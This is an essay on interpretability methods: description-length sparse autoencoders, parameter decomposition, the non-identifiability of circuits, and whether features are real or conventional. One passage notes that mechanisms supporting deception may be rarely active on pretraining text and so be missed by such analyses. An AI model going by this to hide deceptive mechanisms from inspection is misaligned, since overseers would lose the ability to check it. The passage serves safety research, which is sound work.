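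Separate latents also do better if the sender uses the fact that every object has exactly one colour and one shape. The sender can then pick each from a list of ten, which takes 6.64 bits per object, the same as naming a combined latent. If the sender still lists the edges one by one, the separate dictionary needs about 16,260 fewer bits than the combined one, however many objects there are.

The total can favour one dictionary only if something restricts the code used for each. If any code is allowed, the best one for the combined latents might list 20 colour and shape directions and build the 100 combinations from them, which is the same as using the separate dictionary.

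### Description-length SAEs

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, used description length to choose among SAEs. They restrict the code by requiring that people can understand each latent without reference to the others, so the sender has to encode latents independently. If stating a strength takes $B$ bits, describing one activation takes at most about

$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

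For an SAE on GPT-2 with 25,000 latents, an L0 of 65 and 7 bits per strength, this comes to 1,405 bits. Sending the 768 numbers of the original activation at the same precision would take 5,376 bits. The comparison is slightly biased towards the SAE, because its reconstructions lose 7 per cent of the variance.

Ayonrinde and colleagues also considered a dictionary with a separate latent for every possible text of 128 tokens. They give its description length as 13,993 bits per activation, but that figure comes from multiplying the two terms in the formula's brackets. The formula adds them, which gives about 2,006 bits. The SAE's description is still shorter, but by a much smaller margin.

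The formula leaves out the bits needed to send the dictionary, because the sender transmits it only once. This is reasonable for a fixed dictionary but not for one that grows with the data. If a dictionary had one latent for each of a billion recorded activations, naming a latent would take only 30 bits. The dictionary would score far better than the SAE under the formula, even though the sender would also have to transmit a billion directions at 5,376 bits each.

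Ayonrinde and colleagues compared SAEs that had the same reconstruction error on images of handwritten digits. Narrow dictionaries with a high L0 learned small fragments of digits, while wide ones with a low L0 learned latents that looked like whole digits from the training data. A dictionary with intermediate width and L0 gave the shortest description, and its latents resembled pen strokes that several digits could share.

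Description length can also count against feature splitting. Suppose features A and B are each present on 10 per cent of inputs, independently. An SAE with one latent for each feature has an L0 of 0.2 and needs 0.938 bits per input. It could instead learn three latents, for A alone, B alone and both together. This reduces L0 to 0.19 but increases the description length to 0.954 bits. If A and B are still each present on 10 per cent of inputs but occur together on 8 per cent, the three latents need only 0.685 bits, so splitting shortens the description.

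These differences depend on encoding the latents independently. A joint code for all the latents would need the same number of bits for either dictionary, because each dictionary's latents can be computed from the other's. The preference for two latents therefore comes from requiring that people can understand latents one at a time, which is a reasonable requirement for an explanation but not a finding about the network.

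Slightly relaxing the independence rule changes which features are best. Suppose 20 per cent of inputs contain an animal and half of those animals are birds. Separate latents for "bird" and "other animal" take 0.938 bits. Encoding whether there is an animal and, if there is, whether it is a bird takes 0.922 bits. This second code has a higher L0, at 0.3 instead of 0.2, so an SAE trained for sparsity would never learn it.

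These calculations leave out edges and everything else the network does with its activations, so they give the same result for both kinds of network in the colour-and-shape example.

### Splitting the weights

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* applies the principle to a network's weights. Its method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, treats all the weights as one long list of numbers and splits it into components, each a list of the same length. The components have to meet three demands:

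- Faithfulness: the components add up to the original weights. This is a condition on the weights, unlike the earlier kinds of faithfulness.
- Minimality: as few components as possible are needed to reproduce the network's output on each input.
- Simplicity: each component involves few layers and has matrices of low rank. A rank-1 matrix reads one direction and writes one direction, and a matrix of rank $r$ is a sum of $r$ such pieces.

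Minimality and simplicity follow from a description length. With $C$ components, naming an active one takes $\log_2 C$ bits. If each unit of rank costs a further $\alpha$ bits, the description of one input takes

$$L(x) = \sum_{c \text{ active on } x} \bigl(\log_2 C + \alpha\,\text{rank}(P_c)\bigr)$$

where $\text{rank}(P_c)$ is the total rank of component $c$ over all layers. Suppose there are 1,024 components and $\alpha$ is 8. Two rank-1 components cost 18 bits each when they are active. Merging them saves a name, so the pair costs 26 bits, but the sender then pays for both whenever either is needed. Merging is worthwhile if the network needs both on at least 44 per cent of the inputs where it needs one of them. At $\alpha = 16$ the threshold rises to 62 per cent. At $\alpha = 0$, everything merges back into the original network. The researchers describe $\alpha$ as setting the resolution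 of the decomposition, so the principle does not determine how finely to divide the network.

This procedure finds features as a by-product of finding mechanisms. In the toy network that stores five features in two dimensions, a two-by-five matrix compresses the inputs, and its columns are the five feature directions. When one input is active, the network needs only that input's column. The method found five components, each nearly proportional to one column. Their cosine similarity to the columns was 0.998, although they were about 11 per cent too short. The researchers suggest defining a feature as a property of the input that activates a particular mechanism.

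A harder test used a network with 50 neurons that had learned to approximate 100 functions of the form $x + \text{ReLU}(x)$. The method found a component for each function, even though the functions shared neurons. Some components also contained part of a second function. The method also worked when the neurons were spread over two layers, but with more of this mixing.

The method needed too much memory for real language models, since each component could take up as much as the whole network. It also needed careful tuning, including of how many components to keep active.

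### Removing unused parts at random

Components can meet all three demands without describing how the original network works. Suppose 99 components are unrelated networks, each good at one task, and the hundredth is the difference between the original weights and the sum of the other 99. The components are faithful in the required sense, and each input needs only one of the 99. One can rule this out by requiring that the network's output stay the same when unused components are partly or completely removed, in any combination.

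Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, built this requirement into training. They split each weight matrix into rank-1 subcomponents, which take much less memory than full components. For each input, small auxiliary networks predict how important every subcomponent is, on a scale from 0 to 1. If $g_c(x)$ is this importance, the altered weight matrix is

$$W'(x) = \sum_c m_c\,u_c v_c^{\top}, \qquad m_c \text{ drawn at random between } g_c(x) \text{ and } 1$$

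A subcomponent with importance 1 keeps its full strength, while one with importance 0 may keep any fraction of it. Training requires the altered network to reproduce the original network's output, and a penalty pushes the importances towards zero.

This should discourage subcomponents for combinations such as "red square" in a layer that only copies colours and shapes. On a red square, a subcomponent for "red circle" would be labelled unimportant but would still respond to red. Whenever the random draw left it on, its contribution would make the output wrong.

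On the network with five features, the new components had almost exactly the right directions and lengths. Bushnaq and colleagues then added a matrix that copies the two stored numbers unchanged. A transcoder could describe this copying with ever more specialised latents. The new method could use up to 20 subcomponents for the matrix but used only two, the fewest that can add up to it.

The two methods disagreed on the network with 100 functions. The older one split the matrix after the neurons into about 100 components, one per function. The newer one found 50 subcomponents that were active together, equivalent to one component of rank 50. Bushnaq and colleagues think the older result was wrong because of a poor choice of how many components to keep active. But when they set their own penalty too high, the new method also split the matrix into roughly one part per function, with larger errors.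 They were unsure beforehand which answer was right, so this was less of a test against a known answer than the other toy results were.

### Reaching language models

In November 2025, Christensen and Smith adapted the method to transformers in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*. A subcomponent's importance at one token can depend on the rest of the text, so they gave the auxiliary networks access to other tokens. They first tested the method on a two-layer model that finds an earlier occurrence of a token and repeats what came after it. The method recovered the expected two steps. Five of the six matrices needed a single subcomponent, and the sixth, which carries the identity of the repeated token, needed 11.

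They also decomposed GPT-2 small using only two sentences, about the sports that Kobe Bryant and Tiger Woods play, and found 96 active subcomponents. Suppressing the directions of a few of them in the original model made it much less likely to predict the correct sport. The edited model could still answer "Tiger Woods" when asked for the most famous athlete in golf, so the edit affected the association from athlete to sport but not from sport to athlete.

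Using so little text is risky because most of GPT-2's weights are unnecessary for two sentences, and training can turn the leftover components into a new, smaller circuit that GPT-2 does not have. The shortest description of a model's behaviour on a few examples may therefore not describe how the model works. To try to prevent this, Christensen and Smith replaced only some of the layers at a time.

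The largest language model decomposed this way on general text seems to be one with four layers and 67 million parameters. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq et al., May 2026) splits all 24 of its attention and MLP matrices into subcomponents. It replaces some of the random removals with an adversarial search for the combination of unimportant subcomponents whose removal does the most damage. About 10,000 subcomponents remained in use, with an average of 205 needed per token. Quadrupling the number available did not increase the number used, whereas wider transcoders kept splitting their latents.

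Keeping only the subcomponents with some importance raised the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.94, about the level it had reached after 12 per cent of its training. When each method used its own standard training objective, the decomposition needed fewer active parts than transcoders to reach the same loss, but this advantage disappeared when all the methods used the same objective.

### What remains a choice

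Once researchers fix a code, a dataset and an error tolerance, they can use description length to rank explanations made of quite different parts. But none of these methods minimises all four terms of the total. Bushnaq and colleagues did not penalise the edges between subcomponents, which they computed from gradients after training. They acknowledge that a short description of the weights used on an input is only a proxy for a short description of the computation, and that nobody has a principled measure of how simple a subcomponent's computation is.

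Simplicity still depends on vocabulary, because the length of a description depends on the code chosen. Switching between two general-purpose programming languages adds at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a translator. The choice of language therefore matters little when descriptions differ greatly in length, but a translator could easily be longer than the 2,260 bits that separated the two dictionaries above. The rank formula has a similar bias. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* notes that the formula can give a higher complexity score to a computation spread over several layers than to essentially the same computation in one layer.

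The choice of data determines which mechanisms are worth describing. Bushnaq and colleagues announced their 2026 results in a forum post, where one reader raised the case of mechanisms that are rarely active on pretraining text but much more active after further training, such as ones that might support deception. An average over pretraining text gives them little weight, however much they matter to someone checking the model for safety. The reader also doubted that transformers are sparse enough for a complete account of this kind, but would not be surprised if one existed for small models.

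The size of an explanation can depend heavily on how much error is tolerated. Given "The princess lost", the 67-million-parameter model predicts "her" with a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues found six subcomponents that raise this to 0.895 when everything else is removed. If an adversary may choose which of the other subcomponents to leave on, the probability falls below 0.0005. When they searched for a set that withstands such choices, they found 150 subcomponents, and an adversary could still lower the probability to 0.443. Complete robustness may be too strict, because an adversary can also exploit harmless interference. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest requiring robustness only to the removals that someone studying or editing the model would realistically make.

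## Does any evidence single out one pair of features and circuit?

Researchers need description length, or another measure of simplicity, only if more than one explanation fits the network. In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if the data and the model's assumptions allow only one value for it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, applied this idea to explanations of neural networks and found tens of thousands of explanations that fit even a network with six hidden neurons.

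### Counting every explanation of a small network

The network had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output. It computed XOR, which is true when exactly one input is true. Méloux and colleagues could test every circuit in it, meaning every set of neurons and connections that leads from the inputs to the output. 85 of these circuits still gave the right answer every time when the rest of the network was removed.

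They then tried to read the neurons in each circuit as logic gates such as AND and OR. A reading passes if the gates' values follow from one another in the same way as the activations do. For example, a neuron that adds two inputs, each 0 or 1, has the value 0, 1 or 2. It is an OR gate if "true" means any value above 0, and an AND gate if "true" means only 2. Both readings can pass when other neurons in the circuit carry enough information to determine the answer. The average circuit had 536 passing readings, which comes to about 45,500 for the whole network.

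Researchers can also start with an algorithm and look for it in the network. One algorithm for XOR computes "a or b" and "a and b", and returns true if the first is true and the second is false. Another computes "a but not b" and "b but not a", and returns true if either is true. To test for an algorithm, researchers use interchange interventions. They copy the activations that supposedly hold an intermediate value from a run on one input, insert them into a run on another input, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Méloux and colleagues tested two algorithms out of 56 candidates. Both passed perfectly, and there were 159 different ways to match them to the network in total.

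The median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates. Preferring the sparsest circuit still left more than one candidate, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation.

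Language models may differ from these small networks because they have to perform a huge number of tasks with the same weights, which should rule out many explanations. But they are also far larger, and nobody can count all the circuits in a network of that size. In a network only somewhat larger than the small ones, which distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that worked.

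### Aligning any network with any algorithm

Interchange tests become meaningless if a network may encode an algorithm's variables in any way. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved this in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. In their version of the test, a reversible function called an alignment map turns each activation into an equally long list of numbers, some of which stand for a variable in the algorithm. The researcher swaps the numbers for that variable between runs and then reverses the map. If any reversible function is allowed, under fairly weak assumptions every algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with every network that performs it.

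Two of the assumptions help explain why. Different inputs always produce different activations, and at every layer, each possible output can be produced by some activation. A flexible enough map can therefore identify the input from its activation, compute the value the algorithm's variable should have, and after a swap select an activation that produces the required output. As with Lewis's artificial predicate and the tailored bases, the match comes entirely from the definitions.

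Sutter and colleagues tried this on Pythia models with up to 410 million parameters. The task was to complete sentences about two people, such as Juana and Kristi, where "Kristi gave it to" should be followed by "Juana". With nonlinear maps, an algorithm for this task aligned perfectly even with models that had random weights and could not do the task. Linear maps came close to perfect alignment only in the fully trained model.

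The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but not that researchers could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. In the experiments, simpler maps became sufficient as training progressed, so a map's complexity does carry some information about what a network has learned. But researchers have no agreed way to weigh a map's complexity against its accuracy, and those who allow only linear maps rely on an assumption that other studies have found to be false for some concepts.

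SAEs do restrict the encoding, because they describe each activation as a sum of a few directions. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) gives a condition under which such a description is unique. The spark of a dictionary is the size of its smallest set of directions in which one is a combination of the others. If

$$\text{spark}(D) > 2m$$

then no activation has two different descriptions that each use at most $m$ directions from $D$. For the five directions in a plane from the first section, the spark is 3, because any third direction is a combination of the first two. Descriptions are therefore guaranteed to be unique only if one feature is active at a time.

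The condition determines which latents describe an activation once the dictionary is fixed, but not which dictionary to use. In the example of ten colours and ten shapes, the 20 separate directions are all independent, so the description with two active latents is unique. The 100 combined directions have a spark of 4, because "red square" plus "blue circle" equals "red circle" plus "blue square", and this is enough to make the description with one active latent unique too. Both dictionaries satisfy the condition, so it does not help choose between them. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds that it is poorly understood whether the dictionaries SAEs learn satisfy such conditions.

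### Could many circuits be one mechanism?

Having many circuits would matter less if they were all partial descriptions of the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) argue that they are, using a task in which a model sees a sequence of unrelated words, then sees its beginning again and has to predict the word that followed the first time. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, some using common words and others using rarer ones.

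In the largest model, two circuits for words of similar frequency typically shared less than 40 per cent of their combined edges. But edges found only in the circuits for one frequency range improved accuracy on other ranges 81 to 97 per cent as much as on their own range. In all but the smallest model, the edges shared by most frequency ranges recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' accuracy. Makou and colleagues concluded that the search picks from a class of interchangeable circuits. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to follow two rules that relied on different components, and the tests distinguished the two.

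The result also depends on how finely researchers define the circuit. Many studies keep all the outgoing connections of each component in a circuit, including those the search rejected. This raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections, so circuits looked much more complete than they were. Makou and colleagues studied connections between whole attention heads and MLPs, so their work leaves open whether circuits of learned features are also interchangeable.

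Studies of GPT-2 on the task with two names found even less overlap. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, penalised each new search for reusing edges from an earlier circuit. They found two circuits with perfect accuracy that shared only 4 per cent of their combined edges. Twenty circuits averaging 929 edges had 11 edges in common.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) varied seven choices that researchers make when searching for a circuit, such as how to remove an edge and how to measure success. The median overlap among the 7,561 usable circuits was 4 per cent. About 48 per cent of the circuits placed the behaviour mainly in early layers, and 44 per cent placed it mainly in late ones. Their functional agreement was 0.015, on a measure where 0 means no more than chance. Mahale therefore rejects the idea that these circuits are one mechanism described in different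 ways.

The two findings are compatible. Makou and colleagues mostly used one search method with fixed settings, and required circuits that performed well. Mahale compared circuits with 10 to 10,000 edges, selected by different standards, and some of them may be poor explanations. Circuits of the same size led to conflicting summaries 27 per cent of the time, compared with 42 per cent for random circuits, so the searches found some real structure. But even when one method's results are interchangeable, another method might find a different mechanism.

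### Experiments that could narrow the choice

Interventions are the usual way to support an explanation, but they can show that a component matters without showing what it represents. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested this with groups of 12 neurons rather than learned features. In a small Qwen model answering questions about capital cities, setting the chosen neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27 per cent, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. Replacing the chosen neurons' values with their values from other capital questions had almost no effect either, which showed that they carried a nearly constant signal the model needed for every question rather than facts about particular capitals.

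In a second experiment, the model had to get from *The Lion King* to its main character, Simba, and from Simba to the answer, Scar. Yavuz copied the values of 12 neurons from a question whose answer was Simba, and the model then preferred "Simba" to "Scar". Across three models, copying values in this way changed the preference for 28 questions. For 17 of them, two groups with no neurons in common could each change it alone. This was more common when the model had been less confident in its original answer. An intervention may therefore have the predicted effect without singling out the neurons responsible.

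Breaking a link between layers is more informative when two explanations disagree about that link. In the hand-built logic network described earlier, it exposed the cross-layer transcoder's shortcut. For the memorised licence, interventions favoured one of the two accounts but did not settle which was right. Redundancy makes such results harder to interpret, because edges that matter can seem unimportant when tested one at a time. Chen and colleagues found a path of three edges in GPT-2 that performed the names task with 87 per cent accuracy by itself. Removing any one of these edges from the full model left accuracy above 99 per cent, but removing any two reduced it to about 31 per cent.

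Unusual inputs can expose an explanation that relies on a coincidence in the dataset, as they did for Drori's pronoun circuits. But a failure is harder to interpret if the network works differently on the new inputs. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that even models trained with few non-zero weights use different circuits for different templates of the same task, so a circuit that fails on a second template may still correctly describe what the network does on the first.

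Comparing a trained network with a random one tests whether the evidence reflects anything the network has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. They scored the latents with the usual test based on language-model descriptions. Trained and random networks had similar scores in many cases, including the largest model, though the gap was wider in small models. Scores fell almost to chance only when the researchers gave each token a new random encoding every time it appeared.

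Text contains many rare, recognisable patterns, and Heap and colleagues suggest that random layers may preserve them. Latents from random networks tended to respond to one or a few particular tokens, while latents from later layers of trained networks responded to a wider range. A high interpretability score is therefore evidence that a latent tracks something in the text, but weak evidence that the network computes with it. The random-network control for Jacobian sparsity did find a difference between trained and random networks, though the scale of the activations might explain part of it.

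*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes routinely comparing results with those from random networks. Its title refers to a brain-scanning study in which a standard analysis found apparent responses to social scenes in a dead salmon. The comparisons remove this kind of false positive, but they do not help choose between two explanations that both do better on the trained network than on random ones.

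Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe a limit on all these tests. Evidence can narrow the possible explanations only to a class that the available experiments cannot tell apart. They compare this to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet. A new kind of experiment can distinguish between explanations that previously seemed equivalent.

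### Three views of features

Chughtai and Bushnaq are realists about features, meaning they think a network has features of its own, which researchers can find or miss. Their best argument is that two networks can have identical activations and still use them differently, as in the colour-and-shape example. Something about the networks' features then seems to differ, however researchers describe them. One difficulty is Bushnaq's elephant example, in which no single basis suits all of a network's circuits. A realist may have to say that the mechanisms are real and that each has its own features.

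The reader who defended "red square" latents against Chughtai and Bushnaq took a view closer to Poincaré's conventionalism. The reader held that a network does not use human concepts, so researchers are always translating. To find the effect of red on a later feature, one can add up the effects of "red square", "red circle" and every other red latent. The reader agreed that some translations give simpler graphs but denied that the others misrepresent the network.

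This argument holds for only some experiments. Suppose the network reads colour and shape separately, and a researcher changes a red square to a blue one. The researcher subtracts "red" and adds "blue" if the latents are separate, or subtracts "red square" and adds "blue square" if they are combined. The resulting activation is the same, and both circuits predict that the later feature for red switches off and the one for blue switches on.

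If the researcher deletes the colour and leaves the shape, the circuit with separate latents predicts that the later feature for square stays on. The circuit with combined latents cannot predict this. Each combined latent contains equal amounts of colour and shape, so no mixture of them, even with negative strengths, equals "square" alone. The two descriptions are therefore equivalent for ordinary inputs and swaps, but not for deletions. A conventionalist could reply that real inputs never contain a shape without a colour. That is a good reply if the goal is only to explain normal behaviour, but not if the goal is to make the network ignore colour.

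*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* defends a third view, often called instrumentalism. On this view, researchers treat an explanation as a simplified model for answering a chosen set of questions, including questions about interventions, and judge it by how well it answers them. One advantage is that they can measure this without settling which features are real. Méloux and colleagues describe a dispute over one method. Critics objected that its interventions might activate normally dormant pathways and so misrepresent the mechanism. Its defenders replied that its explanations still let researchers predict and control the network's behaviour, which was their purpose.

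The three views have different consequences when two pairs of features and circuit fit all the existing evidence equally well.

| View | If the pairs are rewordings | If the pairs disagree about an untested intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Realist | They describe the same features in two notations | At most one is right, even if nobody runs the test |
| Conventionalist | The choice is a matter of convenience | One is not a translation of the other, so the test should decide |
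| Instrumentalist | Either will do | The test is worth running if the answer matters for the purpose |

Instrumentalists also need a reason to trust an explanation in untested situations, because two pairs that agree so far may give different predictions there. Joshi and colleagues think causal inference can help by specifying the assumptions under which a result should carry over to new conditions.

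It is unclear how many of the known cases are real disagreements. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they propose different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. They compare such explanations to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which describe different quantities but predict the same results. A stricter standard would count two explanations as disagreeing only if they predict different results for some intervention. By that standard, some of the 45,500 readings of the XOR network may be rewordings of one another. For example, reading a neuron as OR rather than AND does not change the predicted output if the rest of the circuit determines the answer either way. Nobody seems to have sorted the readings by this standard.
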